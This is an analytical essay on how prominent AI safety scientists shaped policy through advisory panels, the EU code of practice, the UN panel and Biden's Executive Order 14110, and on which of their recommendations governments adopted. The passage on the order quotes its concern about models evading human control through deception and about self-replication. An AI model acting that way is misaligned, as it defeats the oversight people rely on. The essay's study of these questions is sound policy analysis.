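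If panel members disagree, the chair and secretariat try to help them reach agreement. If that fails, the chair decides, and members can have their dissent recorded in a footnote or an appendix. The rules don't give the writers this option. They do require the report to explain where and why experts in the wider field disagree, but the chair makes the final decision on how it does so.

By 2025 the panel had nominees from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, and many of them were officials. For example, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* lists Canada's nominee as Mona Nemer, the country's chief science adviser. The 2025 edition had 96 contributors, so even if every nominee contributed, the chair brought in nearly two-thirds of the contributors.

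Sunak said that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had inspired the report, but governments play a very different role in the two. As Bommasani explains, governments edit the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science. Once governments have endorsed the summary, they aren't supposed to reopen its content in UN climate negotiations. Bengio doesn't need 30 governments to approve each sentence, so he has more control over the text than the IPCC's scientists do. But because those governments haven't committed themselves to what he writes, he probably has less influence over his readers.

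The Paris summit of February 2025 showed how little influence official advice can have. Bengio's team had published the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report less than two weeks earlier, to inform the summit. The United States was among the countries that had mandated the report, but its vice president, J.D. Vance, told the summit that he was there to talk about "AI opportunity," not AI safety.

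"Managing AI Risks", which Bengio co-wrote, called for regulators with the power to license and halt frontier systems, but as chair he also could not use the report to recommend such powers. He could still advocate policy outside it, and he publicly backed California's SB 1047 in 2024 while he was chair. A legislator who read his endorsement may not have separated it from his neutral role as chair, and the official title could have made it more persuasive.

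Bengio's control over the report's scope matters more for framing. According to the law firm Wiggin, the 2025 edition concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI and how to reduce them, and warns readers that policymaking must also consider the benefits. Even if every sentence is fair, two hundred pages on risk will leave a minister thinking mostly about risk. But the British government had asked for a report on capabilities and risks before Bengio started, so it shares responsibility for the emphasis. Wording from the report can also end up in legislation, as seems to have happened with SB 53 by way of California's working group.

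### From the 2025 edition to the 2026 edition

The 2025 edition came out on 29 January 2025, after an interim version the previous May. Its contributors could not agree on how fast AI would advance in the coming months and years, and gave a range from slow to extremely rapid. They also drew attention to AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision.

According to *International AI Safety Report* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Bengio's team issued a "Key Update" on new capabilities in October 2025 and the second full edition on 3 February 2026. The organisation changed little between editions. Bengio was still chair, the British government still owned the copyright, and several senior advisers served on both.

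According to CEPIS's *International AI Safety Report Released, Warning of Growing Global Governance Gaps*, the 2026 edition describes rapid advances and growing risks, including deepfakes, disinformation and "insufficient oversight" of autonomous systems. If that summary is faithful, the ban on recommendations is weaker than it looks, because calling oversight insufficient comes close to recommending more of it. But CEPIS, a European association of computing societies, may have worded this more strongly than the report does. It also describes the more than 100 contributors as nominees of governments and international organisations, but under the 2024 rules only the advisory panel's members are.

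These editions are weak evidence that the chair changed policy. A researcher would test for that influence by looking for a government that changed a draft rule after reading one of them, as staff in California did after reading their own working group's report.

### A disputed change to the European code

Bengio's European post was closer to rule-making. The EU's AI Act sets general duties for the makers of general-purpose models, and the code of practice sets out how companies can meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the law.

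The European AI Office's *Call for expression of interest* (2024) invited academics and other independent experts to volunteer as chairs of four working groups. The chairs would turn submissions from companies, campaigners and researchers into successive drafts. An opinion article in Euronews (2024) pointed out that this would make them very influential, because in practice they would be writing the text.

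The European Commission named 13 experts on 30 September 2024 to draft its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Bengio chaired the group on technical risk mitigation, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. Three members of the European Parliament had asked the week before how the chairs were being chosen, and Kroet's *European Commission appoints 13 experts to draft AI Code* (2024) reported that the Commission had not yet answered. The Commission had published its criteria but not the list of unsuccessful volunteers. Reuters' *EU picks experts to steer AI compliance rules* (2024) noted that another expert, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had been a policy adviser to the UK government.

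The best-documented dispute over the drafting began in March 2025, when the experts' third draft made it voluntary for companies to assess certain risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported that seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act objected that assessing these risks was "suddenly entirely voluntary". They said the drafters had confused the capabilities that make a model subject to the strictest rules with the harms its maker must then assess. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they asked the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, to reject the code if necessary.

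If Bengio wanted companies to concentrate on extreme risks, making the assessments of other risks optional would have been one way to do it. But companies also wanted fewer duties, and they had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the change had a probability of 0.5 if Bengio's views shaped the list of risks and 0.4 if they didn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, which would raise a prior probability of 25 per cent that his views shaped the list to only 29 per cent.

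The division of work makes Bengio's role even less certain. The group on identifying and assessing risks was responsible for the list of risks, and the AI Office had told it to start from a proposal by the Office's own officials. Bengio's group worked on mitigation. He could have argued for the change in a joint meeting, but so could any of the other experts.

There may be better evidence in the minutes of the company workshops, which the AI Office promised to share with everyone taking part in the drafting (about a thousand people by the first meeting). If companies asked in those workshops for the change that appeared in the third draft, that would suggest it came from lobbying, but if a chair's draft already included the change before the workshops, it would suggest the change came from the chairs or the AI Office.

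The experts delivered the final code on 10 July 2025. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* reports that Brando Benifei, one of the members who had protested in March, welcomed it. He may have got what he wanted, or he may have preferred an imperfect code to none because the legal duties were due to start three weeks later.

The chairs could not impose the code on their own. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to judge whether it was adequate. They approved it, but if they had found it inadequate, the Commission could have written its own rules. Still, unlike the wording of the International AI Safety Report, a change these experts made to the code's wording could affect what companies had to do.

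### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The panel's annual reports cover AI's opportunities and effects as well as its risks, but not its military uses. Like Bengio's other report, they can't prescribe policy. According to a UN FAQ, the panel's findings don't need UN approval.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for panel members. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They include Anna Korhonen, who directs a centre for human-inspired AI at Cambridge. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and forced a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that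 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Ukraine abstained, saying that the expert nominated by Russia had links to the Russian state, including a role managing a state-owned bank.

On 3 March the members elected Bengio as co-chair with Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Because the members voted, the claim that officials picked a like-minded chair is weaker here than in Britain, though UN officials had chosen the members. Bengio had also spent more than two years running a very similar report by then, which was a good reason to elect him regardless of what he had signed.

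The UN's list of applicants would allow a much better test of the three explanations than Bengio's career does. A researcher could take applicants with similar publication records and divide them into signatories of a consensus statement, people who had voiced the same worries without signing, and sceptics. If the signatories did better than the people who shared their worries but hadn't signed, signing itself probably helped. If both of these groups did better than the sceptics, the selectors were favouring a point of view. If all three groups did equally well, standing would be the best explanation. The UN would have to release the applicants' names, and because about 1.5 per cent of applicants got a place, each group would include few successful ones.

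### Do these bodies overrepresent one school?

Critics often complain that such panels draw too heavily on researchers who fear losing control of future AI, and too little on those who study present harms such as discrimination and surveillance. One rough check is to count how many of the 25 people who wrote "Managing AI Risks" serve on them.

The share of members who were also authors of the paper varies a lot between groups. Seven of the 96 contributors to the 2025 International AI Safety Report were authors of the paper. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists a 14-member steering committee for a set of research priorities on AI safety, and seven of those members were authors of the paper. Mindermann was also one of the paper's authors. The committee also includes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

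The European Commission's scientific panel, which advises on enforcement of the AI Act, has 60 members, and Bengio is the only one who worked on the paper. But this doesn't show that the panel is balanced. The chair its members chose, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and several other members work for organisations devoted to AI safety.

It counts in favour of the International AI Safety Report that Bengio also brought in people who disagree with him. Contributors to the 2025 edition included Narayanan, his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor, and Deborah Raji, who is known for her work on auditing AI systems for bias. A 2025 article in *Science* on evidence-based AI policy had 20 authors, seven of whom also contributed to that edition, the same number as from "Managing AI Risks". Dawn Song co-wrote both papers, which suggests that the schools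 are less separate than their arguments imply.

A body that studies a risk will tend to attract people who think the risk is serious. That is a reasonable defence of having many signatories on a panel about loss of control, but a weaker one for a panel that advises on a whole law. The selection rules do little to ensure a range of opinion. The European Commission limits each country to three members and considers gender balance, and the UN has similar rules, but neither has announced a quota for opinions about AI risk. The rules for the International AI Safety Report call for "a breadth of views", but leave it to the chair to find them.

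Scientists are not the only advisers with access, so counting only their posts would miss people like the European Commission's new AI envoy. In 2026, Benifei and 40 other members of the European Parliament asked what would prevent "undue influence by one industrial actor" through him, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026).

Judging whether a school of thought is overrepresented also requires knowing what share of AI researchers belong to it. Bommasani's proposal that the NeurIPS conference organise scientific consensus would help. He suggests three pilots: a standing working group, a track for papers that seek agreement on policy questions, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after. The surveys would be the most useful for assessing advisory panels, because they could show how far the advisers' views differ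 from those of the field.

Bommasani would start with technical questions, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether computing power is a sensible threshold for regulation. Some object that AI researchers disagree too much. He replies that climate scientists did too, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to measure it. Others may say that NeurIPS, as a conference, should stay out of policy. He answers that it already publishes work on policy and that its peer review helps settle which findings the field accepts.

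The proposal has its own selection problem. More than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in 2024, a far wider group than any official panel, but AI companies supply many of the participants and much of the funding. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. The new process might also be led by many of the same people. Bengio sits on the conference's advisory board, and Bommasani contributed to the International AI Safety Report, was a lead writer for California's working group and was one of the 13 experts on the European code.

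## Would the 2023 US executive order have been the same without the scientists?

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress. A fairly small group therefore decided what this one would contain, and some of them have talked to reporters about it. This makes the order a good case for examining in detail what would have happened without the scientists.

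Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) matches the scientists' worries most closely. In it, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on the supply of goods for national defence, to make companies tell the government about their most powerful models, including what they were training, how they protected the models from theft and how the models performed in safety tests. Until officials settled on better criteria, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

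Much of the order dealt with issues such as discrimination, workers' rights, privacy and the government's own use of AI. In the opening paragraph, Biden listed fraud, bias, disinformation, harm to workers and threats to national security among AI's dangers, but not extinction.

### A paper that came too late

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) asked for much of what is in section 4.2 of the order. They wanted regulators to register models, monitor the use of supercomputers and test the most advanced systems for dangerous abilities before release. If the paper had come out in the spring, it would look like the order's source.

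But its reference list includes a web page accessed on 16 October, so the authors were still working on the paper two weeks before Biden signed the order. He and his aides held their final review on Thursday 26 October, after months of meetings (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*). The paper therefore fails the hoop test as a cause of anything in the order except perhaps a late change of wording. Several other access dates are 15 September, so a draft may have been circulating by then, but showing officials a draft would count as private advice. The version that *Science* published the following May cites the order. Anyone who compares only those two documents could easily confuse cause and effect.

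The order's ideas had been in Washington for months before it was issued. On 19 April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of RAND, a research organisation that runs four centres for the federal government, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that the Defense Department "use Defense Production Act authorities to require companies to report" large computing clusters, training runs and trained models. The order used the same statute to require reports on almost the same list.

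Even the thresholds are close. Matheny proposed 10^27 "bit operations" for a training run. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, this equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, or about 1.3 × 10^26 with 8-bit numbers. Biden's figure lies between the two, though people picking a round number for the next generation of models could have chosen it independently.

Another forerunner is "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper that Bengio wrote with Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Lawfare notes that the order also followed earlier work by the administration, including an AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

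| Provision in the order | Request in the October paper | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report the training of powerful models | Model registration; monitoring of model development | Matheny, April |
| Owners report large computing clusters | Monitoring of supercomputer use | Pause letter, March; Matheny, April |
| Companies report tests for help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication | Access for regulators, to test for similar dangers | "Model evaluation for extreme risks", May |
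| Companies report how they protect their models from theft | Security that can withstand state-level hackers | Matheny, April (for defence contracts) |
| NIST writes guidelines for testing and safe development | National and international safety standards | NIST's framework |

The pause letter is the only consensus statement early enough to have influenced Matheny's testimony. Its organisers wanted governments to track large pools of computing power, but they did not name a statute or a threshold. Matheny had already worked on technology policy in the White House and run a research agency for the intelligence services, so he is unlikely to have learned from the letter that large computing clusters matter.

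In another part of section 4.2, Biden told officials to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models. He based this on an order about foreign hackers that Donald Trump signed on 19 January 2021, before any of the statements appeared.

One phrase in the order looks more like the scientists' work. Biden's definition of the models he was worried about includes those that could permit "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". Matheny didn't mention that danger in his testimony, but Bengio and Hinton had been warning about it all year. Still, some people at the AI companies share this worry, and no public draft shows who added the phrase.

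### Other reasons for an order in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, told Boak and O'Brien that the president was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone". Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Boak and O'Brien write that he made labelling AI-generated content a priority because of the possibility of false images and sounds. The pause letter's signatories had also asked for watermarks, but the fake images Biden had seen gave him enough reason to want them without the letter.

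Biden also thought the government had acted too late on social media and told his staff not to move "at a normal government pace". His cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his council of science advisers. He questioned company executives and campaigners at several gatherings, including one in San Francisco in June. Labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with harms that AI was already causing, which helps to explain the order's many pages on discrimination and work. Some of the scientists he met were enthusiastic about AI. A Nobel laureate in physics told him how it could help explain the origins of the universe, and another researcher showed him how it could model extreme weather.

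In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to build safety mechanisms into new models. The order was a natural next step, since companies find it hard to object when the government asks them to report on promises they made in public.

Competition with China had produced AI policy even earlier. Defense Daily reported that a witness at the April hearing, which seems to be the one where senators discussed the pause letter, pointed to the October 2022 export controls as a way to delay China's access to powerful chips. Matheny presented his reporting requirement as a way to keep advanced AI from "bad actors", and an official could have supported it for that reason without thinking about extinction.

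Reed said that he and Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. A rogue AI sinks a submarine in the film's opening minutes. "If he hadn't already been concerned", Reed said, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". Fortune (2023) points out that nobody has said when they watched it, that the film opened on 12 July and that Biden was already alarmed.

Reed, a senior aide who was in the room, said on the record that the film added to the president's worries, which is quite good evidence by the usual standards. Boak and O'Brien don't mention the pause letter or the extinction statement. Still, presumably nobody would conclude that the film is the reason the order contains section 4.2. His account shows that the film caught Biden's attention, and similar testimony about an open letter would show little more.

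### The people who drafted the reporting duty

Two weeks before the signing, a Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023), reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, a non-profit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service trains fellows and helps place them for a year or two. The Chronicle also reports that Open Philanthropy was an early backer of OpenAI.

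Critics thought the network served the big AI companies. Deborah Raji, an auditing researcher, said that only some companies could cope with a licensing regime, so licences would entrench them. According to The New American, Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon and disputed that it had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. Raji's objection doesn't fit the order well, because section 4.2 requires companies to submit reports, not to apply for a licence.

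Fellows working in Congress also couldn't have written a presidential order. RAND's role is much better documented. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had helped to draft the order's reporting requirements. The story relied on an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a summary by Best of AI, a news aggregator. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, repeated Politico's claim that RAND had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4 of the order.

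RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, described its work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. In DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), he says that RAND researches critical topics and then shares the results. But he still conceded that RAND contributed. His concession, a recording that RAND never meant to publish, and a proposal dated six months before the order together come close to a smoking gun for the claim that RAND helped produce the reporting duty.

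Cruz also said that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, a RAND official, gave to Congress on 19 September 2023. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the drafting was probably well under way by then, and Alstott may have been recommending provisions that his colleagues had already helped to write. A match between a rule and one group's wishes also doesn't prove capture, as the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues in work cited by Tran and colleagues. The same is true of the match between the order and the scientists' October paper.

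Together, these accounts are weaker evidence than they seem because several repeat earlier reporting. Lazzaro (2023) based her claim in Fortune that the network was "covertly wielding influence" on Bordelon's October article. The main points about the drafting in DailyAI, Best of AI and Cruz come from Politico's December story. Cruz was also attacking the order as a plan for censorship, so he had a motive to make its origins look bad.

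Open Philanthropy's funding of RAND is weak evidence of who persuaded whom. The foundation gave RAND $10.5 million in October 2023, to spend at Matheny's discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation*. That gift can't have prompted an idea he had already presented to the Senate in April. RAND had received other money from the foundation, but the foundation may simply have chosen to fund someone it agreed with.

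The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) makes the same point about donors in general. Its documents concern an earlier period, when Matheny worked in the White House and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from a Georgetown University think tank. Matheny had founded the think tank, and Open Philanthropy funded almost all of it. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The timing matters for the counterfactual because Matheny left the White House in June 2022, so specialists in AI and security were already working there before ChatGPT existed and before anyone organised a consensus statement.

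Other donors did similar things for other reasons. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid staff in the White House science office.

### Executives on the same list

Even if the extinction statement of May 2023 convinced a White House official that the government had to act, it would be hard to say that scientists had persuaded her, because technology executives signed it too. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) puts Altman at the top of the list of signatories, with Hassabis, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, alongside Hinton. The official might have trusted Hinton because he had just left Google and had nothing to sell, or she might have reasoned that something must be wrong if even the companies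 building AI were worried.

Separating the two effects would require a version of the May statement signed only by scientists. The pause letter comes closest, because Altman and most of the other company heads didn't sign it. If the White House had responded much more strongly to the May statement, the executives' names might explain the difference. But the texts differ too, because only the pause letter made a specific request. Meyer thought the May statement's lack of detail made it easy for executives to sign. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, defended its brevity on the grounds that people might object to small details in a longer text. Because the letters differ in both signatories and content, comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

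The executives also had other ways to reach Biden. They met him and made the July commitments, and Altman publicly asked for regulation. Even if no executive had signed the statement, officials would have heard the same worry from the companies that summer.

Some of the scientists are also hard to separate from the companies. Hinton worked for Google until shortly before he signed. Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of the October paper, advised OpenAI on policy until 2023 and joined a RAND advisory group on technology that year. A researcher trying to work out what would have happened without the scientists, but with the companies, would have to decide which group she belongs to.

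### Taking the scientists away in three steps

The three counterfactuals below all start in March 2023 and keep the officials already in government in their posts. The entries are rough judgements.

| Removed | An order of some kind | Signed by the end of 2023 | With the reporting duty | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The extinction statement alone | Almost certain | Almost certain | Almost certain | High |
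| All public warnings by scientists | Very likely | Likely | Likely | Moderate |
| Researchers' private advice as well | Likely | More likely than not | Doubtful, if RAND's staff count as researchers | Low |

The order would have been almost the same without the *extinction statement*. Matheny had proposed the reporting duty six weeks before the statement, the administration had already begun work on AI, and Hinton would still have been giving interviews. The statement may have helped someone in the White House get AI onto a crowded agenda, but there is no sign that the order depended on it. The October paper is even less likely to have made a difference. The pause letter is slightly more likely than either to have done so, because it came before Matheny's testimony and asked for something similar.

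Removing *all the public warnings* is a bigger change, because they included months of interviews and testimony as well as the letters. But the other pressures would have remained. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five of them (the public reaction to ChatGPT, the companies, civil rights groups, China and the coming British summit) each had an independent 40 per cent chance of being enough to produce an order. The chance that at least one was enough is 1 − 0.6^5, or 92 per cent. Adding the scientists as a sixth pressure of the same strength raises it to 95 per cent, so removing them lowers the chance of an order by three percentage points.

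The weak assumption is that these pressures are independent, since nearly all of them grew out of ChatGPT. If they amounted to only two independent pressures, the chance would be 64 per cent without the scientists and 78 per cent with them, a real but modest effect of 14 points.

Whether the scientists' warnings affected the order's date is harder to judge. Biden signed it just before Vice President Kamala Harris left for the British summit, and Boak and O'Brien describe it as setting out an American position while other countries wrote their own rules. If the warnings gave Rishi Sunak the idea of a summit, then without them Washington might not have had the summit as a deadline. But the British evidence that they did is thin.

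The public warnings probably affected the order's content most in its wording about self-replication and evading human control. Without the warnings, officials might have kept the duty to report and justified it entirely by citing hackers, biological weapons and China.

Removing *private advice* as well makes the biggest difference, but the answer depends on who counts as a scientist. Alstott's title at RAND was senior information scientist, and Matheny had run a scientific research agency. If both count, removing the scientists removes the people who seem to have drafted the reporting duty, and someone else would have had to think of using the Defense Production Act for it. Someone might have, but a clause this specific is much easier to lose than a whole order. Biden could have signed a respectable order on discrimination, labelling and government purchasing without the reporting duty.

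If "the scientists" means only the prominent signatories, almost no evidence remains. Biden's science council met twice about AI, and signatories may have briefed officials or talked to people at RAND, but what they said isn't public. Dated drafts of section 4.2 and a full reply to Cruz, who asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024, would both help a great deal.

A different president would have mattered more than any of these changes. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the legal notes reproduced by CustomsMobile. In a further order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), he instructed his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's. The scientists' statements were still public, and there were more of them than in 2023. In Mackie's terms, a president willing to regulate AI was one of the other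 conditions the warnings needed to have an effect.

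## Which recommendations were taken up, and which were ignored?

Anyone who studies only successes such as Britain's summit, California's SB 53 and Biden's executive order will overestimate scientists' influence, because the requests that governments ignored leave no summit or law to investigate. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that scientists make 50 requests and have no influence, but governments were going to do ten of the 50 things anyway. A list of successes would still contain ten policies, each preceded by a request from scientists. To notice the problem, someone would have to compare those ten requests with the other 40.

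Ignored recommendations can also be compared with adopted ones, which isn't possible when studying a single decision. In "Managing AI Risks", Bengio and colleagues made many requests under the same 25 names. Any authority those names carried applied equally to every request, so it can't explain why governments took up one and not another.

### Eight requests from one paper

The request about funding is the easiest to check. Bengio and colleagues asked large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications were about safety. Publication counts don't measure spending, but they suggest how big a change this would be. A company that spent 3 per cent of a fixed AI research budget on safety would have to cut its other AI research by about 31 per cent to comply.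 No leading developer or major public funder is known to have adopted the target.

Recommendations to give regulators more information did much better. The authors wanted regulators to require incident reports, protect whistleblowers and register frontier models throughout their life cycle. California put incident reports and whistleblower protection into SB 53. In the EU's AI Act, Article 55 makes developers of the riskiest general-purpose models report serious incidents, and Article 87 extends the EU's whistleblower law to breaches of the Act. Registration has made less progress. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order ended when Trump revoked the order. Article 52 of the AI Act requires companies to notify the Commission of models that reach a computing threshold, but this is less than a record kept throughout a model's life.

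The paper recommended holding developers liable for harms they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The EU comes closest with its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies from 9 December 2026. But the Commission proposed that directive in September 2022, a year before the paper, and in 2025 it abandoned a second directive specifically for AI. In the United States, according to Marcus in *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, the ten-year ban on state AI rules that Congress considered in 2025 would also have overridden state laws making AI companies liable for catastrophic damage. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Hurst that big technology companies want responsibility to rest with the businesses that use their models, arguing that only those businesses know the context. Brakel was describing his opponents,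 but it would be a natural position for a developer to take.

Bengio and colleagues also said that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but this does not give it power over a training run. Trump's Executive Order 14409, by contrast, rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in June 2026 he set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release.

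"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" made an unusually demanding recommendation on audits. It called for outside auditors to have on-site access to a model's inner workings from the start of its development. California and New York both dropped even a requirement for yearly audits. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts it appoints, but only in certain circumstances.

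Finally, they asked companies for "if-then" commitments to take specific safety measures if a model turns out to have specific dangerous abilities. At the Seoul summit in 2024, as the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* notes, leading companies pledged to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a risk intolerable. SB 53 then made publishing such a framework a legal duty. Anthropic had published its own in September 2023, the month before the paper first circulated, so the request was partly for something one company was already doing.

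### The pause and the ban

The organisers of the pause letter got neither the six-month halt they wanted from AI labs nor the government moratorium they proposed as a fallback. Hurst cited Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as evidence that companies had carried on. Those models are poor examples, since the letter asked for a pause only on systems more powerful than GPT-4, but he was right that companies had carried on. Some companies did pause parts of their work in 2026, after incidents involving their own models.

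The superintelligence statement asked for more. According to the Future of Life Institute, it calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". A signatory writing in Asia Times contrasted this with the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The same article gives the statement's release date as 22 October 2025, a month later than the date on the organiser's page.

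The date matters because senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 29 September. The bill defined artificial superintelligence and called for options for preventing or managing it, possibly including nationalisation. Companies that released an advanced model without taking part in a federal testing programme would pay at least $1 million a day. If the signatory's date is right, the published statement can't have introduced the idea of superintelligence to the Senate, although the senators could have seen a draft earlier.

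The first serious attempt at a ban came almost a year later, on 3 September 2026, when senator Bernie Sanders and representative Greg Casar announced a bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, and punish offenders with up to 20 years in prison.

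The bill's ban resembles the one in the statement but is stricter in one respect, because it is permanent, while the signatories would lift theirs under certain conditions. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office justified the bill by pointing to recent incidents and to companies that had said they would pause if necessary but hadn't. The two versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, were still in committee when The Standard described them. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

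### A deadline at the end of 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an international agreement, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Further down, the same page describes a much easier target for that date, either a UN resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations or a joint statement by willing states that launches talks on a treaty. Anyone judging the campaign after the deadline will have to decide which of these it promised.

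By late November, governments had not met the harder target. The campaigners had suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February. There, 86 countries signed a statement that contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026). The United States signed too, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said it would "totally reject global governance of AI". This is hard to reconcile with the campaigners' claim that Vice President Vance supports binding international guardrails.

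Political interest grew in the autumn. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for red lines (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'*, 2026). Norway and Finland gathered 32 states and the European Commission behind a call for control of frontier models (HeadTopics, *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*). President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call for AI Security (dpa-AFX, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Either of these two joint calls might generously be counted as a step towards the campaigners' easier target, but neither is known to have started treaty negotiations.

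The UN resolution that did advance in November, drafted by Russia, focused mainly instead on widening access to AI and preventing a few companies and states from monopolising the technology. A General Assembly committee passed it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* calls this a political appeal rather than an agreement, and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres's timetable runs to late 2027, well past the campaigners' deadline. His envoy had already said the framework would not be a treaty.

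Autonomous weapons are a useful test because the campaigners list them as a possible red line and most governments already want rules. In October, 163 states voted in the General Assembly for negotiations and five voted against, including the United States and Russia, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). That majority wasn't enough to overcome objections from the countries building the weapons. Talks in Geneva a month later ended with an agreement to keep discussing a possible accord until 2028, and activists blamed the military powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

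### Eleven requests compared

The table compares the scientists' requests. "Full" uptake means that at least one major jurisdiction has a binding rule that does most of what they asked for, and "partial" means a narrower rule. Companies count as "divided" if a leading developer, or some of its senior staff, backed the measure or something close to it. All entries are rough judgements.

| Request | Uptake by late November 2026 | Cost to developers | Company support |
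|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause | None; no company or government acted on it | High | No |
| A third of AI research budgets for safety | None known | High | No |
| Incident reporting | Full (SB 53; AI Act, Article 55) | Low | Divided |
| Whistleblower protection | Full (SB 53; AI Act, Article 87) | Low | Divided |
| Model registration | Partial (AI Act, Article 52) | Low | Divided |
| Developer liability | Partial (Product Liability Directive) | High | No |
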